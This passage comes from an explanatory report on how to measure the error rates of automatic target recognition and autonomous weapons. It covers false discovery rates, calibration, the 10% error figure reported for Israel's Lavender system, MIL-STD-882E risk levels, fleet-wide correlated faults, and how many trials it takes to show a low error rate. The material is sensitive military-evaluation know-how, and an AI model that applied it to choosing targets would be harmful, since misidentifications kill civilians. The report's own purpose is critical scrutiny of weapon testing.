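The probability of correct classification excludes every target that the software missed. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024), which describes a search for unexploded bombs on a runway, counts a bomb as detected even if the software gives the wrong type, then calculates the share of detected bombs that the software named correctly. A developer can therefore raise the classification figure by making the detector ignore faint or half-hidden objects, which are the hardest to name. Multiplying the probability of detection by the probability of correct classification removes this advantage, because it gives the share of all targets that the software both found and named correctly. In the invented test, that share was 79%.

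All these rates depend on which targets the commander's order permits. If the commander allows attacks only on tanks, the army lorries become non-targets, and the false-positive rate falls from 8% to about 2% (9 of 400), although neither the software nor the images have changed. Testers have to decide in advance what counts as a target, including whether the civilian version of an army lorry does. The matrix also leaves out some important distinctions. A T-72 tank in enemy service and one in a NATO army belong in the same row, so software that reports both as T-72s gets a perfect score but could still cause fratricide.

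### Trading detections against false alarms

Most recognition software gives each object a confidence score, often between 0 and 1, and its users choose a threshold above which an object counts as a target. If they lower the threshold, the software finds more tanks but also flags more tractors as tanks. The probability of detection therefore means little by itself, because software that reported a target at every pixel would detect every real target.

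A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to evaluate radars. Software that cannot tell targets from non-targets produces a diagonal line, because it flags both equally often. The better the software, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where the software would detect every target and flag nothing else.

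People often summarize the ROC curve by the area beneath it, which is 1 for perfect software and 0.5 for random guessing. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. It is a poor basis for choosing a weapon because it includes thresholds that no commander would use. Two systems can have equal areas even though one detects 80% of targets and the other 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

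A threshold that gave one error rate on one set of images may give a different rate on another. Some radar detectors let the engineer set the desired probability of a false alarm. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) distinguishes this setting from the rate measured in a test. A buyer who reads a false-alarm figure on a data sheet should ask whether it is the setting or the measured rate.

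### Why the same software errs more often where targets are rare

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The software flags 95% of targets and 1% of everything else. On average it flags 9.5 targets and 9.9 of the 990 non-targets, so its false discovery rate, the share of flagged objects that are non-targets, is 51%. In another area, where 100 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same software flags on average 95 targets and 9 of the 900 non-targets, and its false discovery rate is about 9%.

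The software is equally good in both valleys. What differs is the base rate, meaning the share of targets among all the objects. (For diseases, as the University of Dundee's *Base rates and error rates* notes, the same quantity is called prevalence.) If *d* is the probability of detection, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the base rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

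A stricter threshold makes the system less likely to mistake something else for a target, but it also makes the system miss more targets. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows show what might happen if the user changed the threshold.

| Threshold | Targets detected | Non-targets flagged | False discovery rate with 10 targets in 1,000 | False discovery rate with 100 targets in 1,000 |
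| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 83% | 31% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 51% | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 11% | 1% |

Test sets rarely have the same base rate as a battlefield. If half the test images show targets, software with the middle threshold has a false discovery rate of about 1%, and its manufacturer can truthfully say that 99% of the objects it flags are targets. In the first valley, where targets are rarer, about half of the objects the same software flags are not targets.

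The base rate can also change during a campaign. As one side's tanks are destroyed or hidden, targets make up a smaller share of the objects present, so a larger share of what the software flags is something else. Once no tanks remain, everything it flags as a tank is a false alarm. A commander who judges the munition by its first week of results will therefore underestimate the share of its later identifications that are wrong.

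### Errors per object, per hour or per attack

Engineers use many denominators for false-alarm rates. The textbook chapter lists false alarms per million pixels, per image, per square kilometre, per hour and per square degree of the sensor's view. In video at 30 frames a second, one warm rock could count as 30 false alarms every second if the tester counts each frame separately, or as a single false alarm if the tester counts rocks. Rates per square kilometre are hard to verify because somebody has to label everything on the ground. The chapter estimates that testers would have to label an area nearly the size of Connecticut to confirm a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre.

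The error rate for the drone over the first valley depends on whether errors are counted per non-target examined, per attack or per launch. Suppose the drone is a loitering munition that can examine 50 objects before its battery runs out and attacks the first one it flags. Its false-positive rate is 1% per non-target examined, but 51% of its attacks hit a non-target. Some munitions flag nothing and come down without attacking, so if errors on different objects are independent, about 32% of launches end in an attack on a non-target.

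Converting one error rate into another requires knowing what the sensor encountered. Over a road where the camera sees 600 objects an hour, almost all of them civilian, a 1% false-positive rate means about six wrong flags an hour. Over a desert where it sees ten objects an hour, the same rate means about one wrong flag every ten hours. If a firm tested its weapon over the desert and published the hourly figure, the weapon would look sixty times safer than a rival with the same false-positive rate tested over the road.

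Papers also define the same abbreviation differently. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar methods, defines FAR, the false alarm rate, as false alarms divided by all non-targets. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), which covers systems for spotting drones, defines it as false alarms divided by all alarms. The software in the first valley has an FAR of 1% by the first definition and 51% by the second. The drone-spotting method also measures false positives by how long a wrong track lasts, so a bird that the system follows for a minute counts more than one it follows for a second.

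### What recent results measure

Most tests published in 2025 and 2026 do not measure the risk to civilians. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage is private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The best approached 30% average precision, and all performed poorly on small objects seen from the air.

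Average precision combines several of the measures above. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. Recall is another name for the probability of detection. Testers plot precision *P* against recall *R* as the threshold moves, and average precision is the area under that curve:

average precision = ∫ *P*(*R*) d*R*, for *R* from 0 to 1

The figure covers all thresholds at once, so 30% does not mean that 70% of the reports were wrong. It also depends on how precisely the software has to locate each object. The software draws a box around the object, and testers calculate the overlap by dividing the area this box shares with the labelled box by the total area the two boxes cover. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one detector in this way on a single dataset.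 The detector scored 91% when an overlap of 0.5 was enough and 76% when 0.75 was required. A badly drawn box may cause a gun to miss, but that is a different error from mistaking a bus for a tank.

Liezenga and her colleagues could not have measured how often detectors confuse military and civilian vehicles, because they merged the two into one class. This suited their aim of testing detectors trained on civilian pictures, but a detector that scored 100% on their test might still be unable to tell a tank from a bus.

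*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on images closer to combat. The researchers cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine, labelled them by function (such as armoured personnel carrier or military truck), and gave them to a general image-and-text model without training it for the task. Its accuracy was 81% on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, a variation that a single average would hide. The paper was mainly about a method for finding patterns in such errors, so these figures don't represent the best that a military developer could achieve. They also exclude failures to detect a vehicle, because people had already cut the vehicles out of the videos.

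Many benchmarks contain no civilian objects that the software could mistake for targets. A set of combat videos in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) has three classes, all of them military. Testers can use such data to measure how often software mistakes an armoured vehicle for a truck, but not how often it mistakes a school bus for one. MSTAR, the standard collection of radar images of vehicles, originally included a decoy. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), the vast majority of studies left it out and so could not calculate a false-positive rate, because they had no non-targets to test. The same survey reports that software can score well on MSTAR even with the vehicle removed from the image, because the training and test images have similar backgrounds.

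*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) uses MSTAR alongside ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar collection that contains 40 models of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle. Civilian images like these could supply the missing non-targets, but testers would need to mix them with military images from the same sensor. Otherwise, the software might learn to tell the radars apart instead of the vehicles.

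### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that nine in ten objects with a score of 0.9 are targets. In symbols, P(target | score = *s*) = *s*.

Testers check this by grouping objects with similar scores and counting the targets in each group. If 200 objects scored about 0.9 and only 150 were targets, the software is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that level. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps over all the groups:

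expected calibration error = Σ (objects in group ÷ all objects) × |share of targets in group − average score in group|

The average gap between the software's scores and the share of objects that are actually targets can be low even if the software is badly overconfident above the firing threshold. Most objects in a search are rocks, cars and sheds with scores near zero, and accurate scores for these keep the average low. Testers should therefore report the gap for high-scoring groups separately.

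Scores can also be miscalibrated when targets are rare. The textbook chapter notes that developers often assume every class is equally common. Suppose they train software on images, half of which show targets, and its scores are well calibrated for that mix. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of a target are 9 to 1. Over the first valley, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99, so a score of 0.9 raises them to only 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A programmer who knew the base rate could correct the score, but an operator searching for hidden tanks generally doesn't know how many there are.

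### Objects the software has never seen

A classifier trained only on tanks, army lorries and buses has no category for a combine harvester. Many classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the categories they know, even when an object belongs to none of them, so they can give "tank" a high enough probability for the harvester to pass even a high threshold.

Developers can add a category for everything else, but they can fill it only with examples they have thought of. Testers can check how well this category works by including confusers, objects that resemble targets but that the software should reject. The confuser rejection rate is the number of confusers rejected divided by the number shown. To see how the software treats an unfamiliar type of vehicle, testers can leave that type out of the training images and include it in the test. With 40 civilian models, they could do this 40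 times, leaving out a different one each time.

A rejection rate covers only the confusers chosen for the test, and one type may cause most of the errors. US Air Force testers call such objects "bad actors". Suppose software wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 non-targets, a false-positive rate of 1%. If all 10 are among the 20 combine harvesters in the test, the false-positive rate for harvesters is 50%. This hardly matters in a desert, but in farmland at harvest time the overall 1% rate could lead a commander to expect far fewer wrong attacks than the munition will make.

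### People whose status a camera cannot record

When a system has to identify people, testers often measure something simpler than whether an attack would be lawful. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched images for armed people, with or without help from a detector. An unarmed person marked as a target counted as a false alarm. An American programme to distinguish friendly from hostile people on foot counted a person as identified if the software could tell that they were carrying a large weapon rather than timber or farm tools.

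Seeing a rifle isn't enough to establish a person's status. A shepherd may carry one to guard against thieves, and a surrendering soldier may still have his slung over his shoulder. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on what he is doing and why. Two men loading pipes onto a pickup could be plumbers or a mortar crew, and the analyst who labels the image may be unable to tell which. If the analyst guesses and the software learns to reproduce those guesses, it can score 100% accuracy even though its ability to identify civilians was never tested.

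Staged exercises solve part of the problem because the testers know each actor's role. The results show how well the software recognises actors who behave as the scriptwriter expected. A label based on appearance comes much closer to answering the legal question for tanks than for people, except when the crew is surrendering.

### The 10% error of Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli military system, tries to infer people's status from surveillance data instead of images. Abraham's account in *Lavender* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats it as a decision-support system and notes that the public evidence about it comes mostly from such interviews.

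According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They concluded that 90% belonged to Hamas, and the army then approved the system for wide use. News reports have since cited the remaining 10% as Lavender's error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, calls it an apparent "misidentification rate".

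The staff sampled people whom Lavender had flagged, so the 10% is a false discovery rate, meaning the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, not the share of civilians who were flagged. According to one of the officers, the system listed 37,000 people at its peak. If 10% of them were wrongly listed, that is 3,700 people, or about 0.16% of the civilians in a population of 2.3 million. If the calculation includes only civilian men, and adult men are perhaps a quarter of the population, the false-positive rate is closer to 0.7%. A rate well below 1% can therefore still mean that thousands of people are wrongly listed for attack. The sample can't be used to estimate how many militants Lavender missed, because it included nobody with a low score.

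Lavender's developers may have had no way to measure its false-positive rate directly. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli officer's presentation about a tool it believes to be Lavender or based on the same technology. The officer described a method that learns from known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unconfirmed. Measuring a false-positive rate requires people known to be civilians, but the unconfirmed group includes an unknown number of militants.

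The army's own staff decided which identifications were correct, and the standard they used is unclear. When describing the sample, Abraham refers to people who belonged to Hamas, but elsewhere he writes that 10% of those listed were not in its military wing. These groups differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police and civil defence. If the checkers counted a civil defence worker as a member of Hamas, they marked as correct the identification of someone the law would normally protect, and the share of civilians on the list was higher than 10%.

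The same problem may have affected the training. A source who worked with the data scientists told Abraham that the scientists had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, their sample could not have exposed the mistake. The English version of the investigation, quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, refers to "what are regarded as 'errors'" in about 10% of cases, which leaves open who regarded them as errors.

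The figure also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Officers set the score above which a person became a target, and one of them told Abraham that they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. Lowering it brought in more police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose the original list had 27,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower threshold added 10,000 more, 30% of them wrong. The false discovery rate for the whole list would then be about 15%, but nobody would know that without drawing a new sample.

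The 10% is an error rate per listed person, not per attack. The same officer said a common error occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home. A checker who looked only at whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas would have marked that entry as correct. In other cases, the army bombed a house after the intended person had left. The 10% also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died in these attacks.

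The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and, according to The Washington Times (2024), says that its analysts must verify each target independently. If they did so thoroughly, they removed some of the wrong names before any attack, which made the error rate among people attacked lower than the rate on the list. Abraham's sources describe a check that took about 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male. Such a check would remove any women from the list but would not remove men the system had listed by mistake.

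## Setting an acceptable rate and the number of trials needed to show it

The Israeli officers who reportedly approved Lavender after a sample came back 90% correct had in effect decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable and that several hundred names were enough to establish it. Anyone who buys an autonomous weapon has to make the same two decisions. The acceptable rate is a policy choice, but the number of trials needed to show that a weapon meets it is a statistical question, and that number is often discouragingly large when the acceptable rate is low.

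### Who decides what is acceptable

The US Department of Defense's directive puts no number on "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, so the three senior officials who review each weapon decide what is acceptable. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that the planned tests will establish reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials review the test results. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need.

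The standard therefore rises with the harm a weapon could do, which seems right. A drone that could sink a ferry needs better evidence than one that jams radars. But if reviewers don't set an acceptable rate before they see the results, they will be tempted to pick one that the weapon has already met. Testers also need the rate early because it determines how many trials they have to run.

### The American safety standard

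The directive requires weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E, a standard for all American defence systems. Its text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines an acceptable risk as one that the responsible official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". That definition does not help the official decide, but the rest of the standard is more useful because it requires engineers to rate each hazard by how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is.

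Accidents fall into four classes of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million, marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and negligible below that. The table combines these classes with five levels of probability.

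| Probability level | Chance of an accident | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | below one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

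An attack that could kill a bystander belongs in the catastrophic column of the risk table, where no probability brings the risk down to low. Engineers can avoid a higher rating only by removing the hazard, and the standard does not let them cite training or warnings as proof that they have done so. A weapon with a high rating is still allowed if an official formally accepts the risk and a representative of the weapon's users agrees, but nobody in this procedure represents the people who live where it will be used.

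The classes are too coarse for comparing weapons. One death and fifty deaths are both rated "catastrophic". "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so a munition that kills the wrong person once in 2,000 launches gets the same rating as one that does so once in 900,000. The committee that drew up the levels had too few to space them all a factor of ten apart. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it seemed unattainable.

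The percentages are examples from an appendix, and programmes may define their own. Programmes also have to say what the chance refers to, such as one missile firing, one flight hour or the life of one item. A loitering munition flies once, so its life is a single launch. If 5,000 munitions each have a 0.05% chance of attacking a bystander, the risk from any one of them is remote, but a force that uses them all should expect two or three such attacks.

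The standard also states that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data", so engineers must classify software by how much control it has. The top category is for software that acts without any possibility of safe intervention. If such software could cause a death, the developers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth, which shows diligence but doesn't produce an error rate. If they skip any of this work, the software's contribution to the risk counts as high.

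GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. The Pentagon issued it as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm.

### People as the benchmark

Another way to set an acceptable rate is to use the rate at which people make the same mistake. A commander who does not send an autonomous weapon will usually send soldiers or pilots, who also attack the wrong targets, sometimes deliberately. If the machine errs less often than they do, refusing to use it leads to more deaths. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that it was too early to ban them.

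Regan and Davidovic (2023) similarly argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that testers should compare a weapon with the available alternatives for the same job, human or not, in each environment where a force might use it. This is better than a single human benchmark because a machine may beat people at spotting ships on the open sea but do far worse than they do in a village.

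Hardly anyone knows the human error rate. To calculate it, a force would need to count its wrong attacks and every time a soldier looked at a civilian car and held fire, and armies don't record the latter. The rate also depends on the circumstances. A frightened sentry at a night checkpoint and an analyst with hours of drone video are doing different tasks with different information, so neither is a benchmark for the other. If the human rate is very low, measuring it takes as many observations as measuring a machine's.

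Testers can partly avoid this problem by showing people the same scenes they show the weapon. This compares recognition fairly, but it leaves out fear and fatigue, which probably make soldiers perform worse in war than in a test. It may also leave out things soldiers do well, such as waiting for a better view or asking someone by radio.

Comparing error rates with even a reliable human benchmark can mislead if the weapon changes how often a force attacks. Suppose crews make 100 attacks a month and 2% of them, or two, hit the wrong thing. Cheap autonomous munitions with a 1% error rate might let the force make 500 attacks a month, five of which would hit the wrong thing. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra 400 attacks achieve.

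### When every copy makes the same mistake

Scharre raises a different objection to comparing average error rates. People are idiosyncratic, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, but copies of a weapon run identical software and share its flaws. He argues that even if autonomous weapons fail less often than weapons under human control, a whole fleet failing together could cause mass fratricide or start a war during a crisis.

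Suppose that 1,000 human crews each attack the wrong target 1% of the time, independently of one another. If each crew makes one attack, about ten attacks will be wrong, and very rarely more than 20. Now suppose that 1,000 munitions run the same software, which works perfectly except in a certain kind of fog that occurs one day in a hundred, when it misidentifies lorries as missile launchers. The munitions' average error rate is also 1%, but on a foggy day all 1,000 attack lorries.

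On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the aircraft crossed the international date line and lost all their onboard computers at once. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

A hundred human crews will also make the same mistake if they receive the same faulty intelligence, and may do so if they had the same bad instructor. Identical software has the advantage that engineers who find a flaw can correct every copy. Before a weapon is fielded, the Department of Defense requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But this helps only after someone notices the flaw, and by then much of the fleet may have attacked. A buyer should therefore ask for both the average error rate and the number of copies that could fail together.

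### How many attacks happen before someone stops the weapon

A fault that lasts does more harm the longer the weapon keeps attacking. If every attack after the fault sets in is wrong, then

expected wrong attacks per mission = *q* × *k*

where *q* is the chance that a fault sets in during a mission and *k* is the number of attacks the weapon then makes before somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Scharre lists what determines *k*, including how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how long people take to intervene.

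The drones in this invented example each carry six missiles and can attack every four minutes.

| Control | Chance of a fault per mission | Wrong attacks per fault | Wrong attacks expected in 1,000 missions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An operator approves each attack and notices the fault after the first | 0.5% | 1 | 5 |
| An operator watches and needs 12 minutes to stop the drone | 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
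| Nobody is in contact with the drone | 0.1% | 6 | 6 |

The drone in the last row is one-fifth as likely to develop a fault as the one in the first, but it does more harm. If 20 drones of that type are in the air when a shared fault appears, they can make 120 wrong attacks in under half an hour.

Scharre illustrates the same point with weapons that home on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a faulty seeker has little time to find the wrong radar. Israel's Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find one, but it can hit only one target because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

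Human supervision reduces *k* only if the supervisor understands what is going wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators with about 2,000 alarms in their control room took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, far longer than a fast-firing weapon would take to empty its magazine.

The acceptable fault rate for a weapon depends on how many wrong attacks it can make before someone stops it. Suppose a department will accept one wrong attack per 1,000 missions. For a drone that someone can stop after its first attack, the acceptable fault rate is one mission in 1,000. The rate falls to one in 6,000 for a drone that fires all six missiles before anyone can stop it, and testers would need about six times as many trials to show the lower rate.

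### How many error-free trials it takes

A trial might be one non-target shown to the weapon or one whole flight, and the error rate is then per non-target or per flight. If *p* is the chance of an error in one trial, the chance of no error in that trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of no error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the department wants to know that the error rate is below 1%. A weapon that actually errs 1% of the time could still get through a short test by luck. It would pass ten trials 90% of the time and 100 trials 37% of the time. Testers usually want this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives the condition

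(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for *n*, the smallest sufficient number is

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

If the weapon completes 299 trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate *p* is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the number of trials needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 459.

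By these numbers, the safety standard's levels are hard to meet by testing alone. A fatal hazard leaves the high category when its probability falls below 0.1%. At 20 flights a day, showing that takes about five months without an error. Showing that the probability is below one in a million, as the medium category requires, would take about 410 years.

For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the formula reduces to *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also gives the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the results, which is about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without an error. If a manufacturer reports 60 flawless trials, the error rate could still be as high as 5%.

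The 95% means that a weapon with an error rate of 1% or more would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this weapon's error rate is below 1%.

### What one error costs

If testers allow one error, a bad weapon has more ways to pass, so they need more trials. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

where the second term is the chance of exactly one error. For *p* = 1%, this gives 473 trials.

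| Error rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The shortest test is often a poor choice because it fails many weapons that meet the limit. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Even a weapon with a 0.1% error rate fails about a quarter of the time. If testers instead plan 473 trials and allow one error, the weapon with the 0.1% rate passes 92% of the time. A developer who is confident in the product therefore has good reason to ask for the longer test.

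Testers have to choose between these tests before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one error, and extend the test to 473. The weapon now has two chances to pass, so a weapon with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Repeated extensions would raise that figure further.

Changing the software after an error causes a more serious problem. The developer may find out why the munition attacked a tractor, retrain the software and ask the testers to ignore the error. But the 250 successful trials before the error also tested the old version. Retraining can create new errors as well as remove old ones, so the cautious course is to restart the count from zero.

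### Why repeated trials at one site count for less

The formulas assume that each trial gives the testers new information. Ten flights over the same valley on the same afternoon, past the same parked vehicles, don't meet this assumption, because if the software can tell those vehicles from tanks on the first flight, it will probably do so on the other nine. Flying ten copies of the munition instead of one doesn't help, since they all run the same program. In the extreme case, running the software on one image 1,000 times usually counts as only one trial.

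Statisticians measure this with the correlation *r* between trials in the same group. It is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if every trial in a group must end the same way. For groups of *m* trials, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent trials. Suppose testers make 300 runs in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. If none of the runs produces an error, the testers can claim an error rate below about 3.6%, rather than the 1% they would get by treating all 300 runs as independent.

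More runs at the same 30 sites would add little, because any number of runs there is equivalent to at most 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 independent trials. Spreading the 300 runs over 150 sites, with two at each, would make them equivalent to about 231. A test manager with a fixed budget should therefore pay for travel to more sites before paying for more flights, unless moving the equipment is very expensive.

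The value of *r* is the weak point, because testers can't estimate it from a test without errors, in which all the groups look the same. They have to take it from earlier tests, or from the software's confidence scores, which vary even when its decisions are all correct. The design effect also accounts only for the grouping that testers know about. For example, if testers of the munitions that fail in fog treat sites as the groups and fly on 50 days, there is a 61% chance that none of those days will have fog and they will see no errors. Their chance of finding the flaw depends on the number of days and hardly at all on the number of flights.

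### Getting more from each trial

Testers can save trials by choosing the conditions carefully. In a US Air Force thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Higdon (2001) criticised the usual practice of starting from a standard condition and changing one factor at a time. A factorial design instead varies several factors together.

Suppose testers want to know how camouflage, earth walls and darkness affect recognition, and can run 400 trials. If they change one factor at a time, they run 100 trials in the standard condition and 100 with each change, so they measure the effect of camouflage by comparing 100 trials with 100. A full factorial design has eight conditions, one for every combination of the three factors, with 50 trials in each. Half of the trials include camouflage, so the testers can compare 200 with 200. They can also learn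 whether camouflage reduces recognition more in the dark, which the first design cannot show because it never combines the two.

The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Seven factors with two settings each make 128 combinations. A fractional design tests perhaps 16 of them and relies on the assumption that complicated combinations have little effect of their own. With the three factors above, testers could set up only four of the eight conditions, the standard one and each pair of difficulties. But if earth walls and darkness together were unusually hard for the software, testers would wrongly attribute this effect to camouflage. The assumption is risky for weapons because the worst mistakes may well come from unusual combinations.

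Logistic regression lets testers use all the trials together instead of analysing each condition separately. It models the odds of an error as

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* describes a condition, such as 1 for darkness and 0 for daylight, and each *b* is the size of that condition's effect. Suppose the odds of wrongly flagging a bus are 1 to 99 in daylight, and that darkness triples them, as does a tree that hides half the bus. The model then predicts odds of 9 to 99 for a half-hidden bus at night, an error rate of about 8%, even if nobody tested that combination. The prediction is only as good as the assumption that the two effects multiply. A modeller can add a term for the combination, but then needs trials that include it.

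Higdon found that factorial designs and logistic regression gave more accurate estimates than the usual methods. However, he tested them on results simulated with a logistic model, which favors logistic regression. He also simulated target detection, which is common, while wrong attacks are rare. Logistic regression needs enough errors to estimate how each factor affects the error rate. A common rule of thumb is about ten errors per factor, so with three factors and an error rate of 1%, testers would need around 3,000 trials. If the weapon makes no errors in the trials, the model cannot show which conditions are dangerous.

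These designs spread the trials over more varied conditions and show where the errors are concentrated, but none of them reduces the 299 trials needed to rule out an overall error rate of 1%.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can reduce the number, because they let testers count what they already know. The testers begin with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the error rate before the test, and update it as results come in. A simple prior treats the earlier evidence as equivalent to 200 error-free trials. After *n* further trials without an error,

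probability that the error rate is below *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺²⁰⁰

For a 95% probability that this weapon's error rate is below 1%, *n* + 200 must be at least 299, so 99 new trials are enough. This probability is also what most officials want to know.

The reduction in trials comes entirely from the prior, which in this example gives an 87% probability that the rate is below 1% before testing begins. The prior's 200 trials might represent tests of an earlier version, or 1,000 simulated runs each counted as a fifth of a trial. If the prior is too optimistic, the shorter test will do little to correct it. A weapon with a true error rate of 1% passes a 99-trial test 37% of the time, but a 299-trial test only 5% of the time. A reviewer should ask how a more sceptical prior would change the result, and be especially wary if the manufacturer supplied the original one.

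### Weapons that cannot meet the number

No practical test is long enough to demonstrate the lowest error rates. Regan and Davidovic suggest that militaries may have to give up precise risk figures for weapons that use AI and accept some risk of failure, while making sure that the weapons fail "gracefully", without causing harm. In the formula for expected harm, that means reducing *k* when nobody can show that *q* is small enough. An engineer could limit a drone to one attack before it has to contact an operator, and check in a few dozen trials that the limit works. That takes much less time than showing that the recognition software errs less than once in 6,000 missions.

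They also favour gradual deployment, in which a force starts with the less risky tasks and allows the weapon to do more without supervision as evidence accumulates. A navy might first use a munition in open water, with an operator approving each attack, and record what the software would have attacked on its own. Every vessel the software classifies adds a trial at little extra cost, though the navy would have to establish what each one was. After 2,995 independent trials without an error, the navy could claim an error rate below 0.1% in open water. It would still need a new set of trials before using the munition near a harbour.

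## Designing tests that resemble the battlefield

A navy that has completed 2,995 error-free trials of a munition over open water still knows little about how the munition will behave near a harbour. Testers try to close such gaps by making tests more like the intended use. Realistic tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers usually start with recordings and finish with a few missions run by ordinary soldiers.

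### From recordings to trained users

Testers can show recognition software thousands of recorded buses and tractors in an afternoon, find out which ones it mistakes for tanks, and repeat the same test on the next version. But a recording does not react to the software's decisions. A real munition that mistook a tractor for a tank would turn towards it and get a closer view, and the software might then correct the mistake or become more confident in it. In a recording, the camera keeps following the path its pilot chose. Recordings also contain only what somebody filmed, which seldom includes a column of refugees or a surrendering crew.

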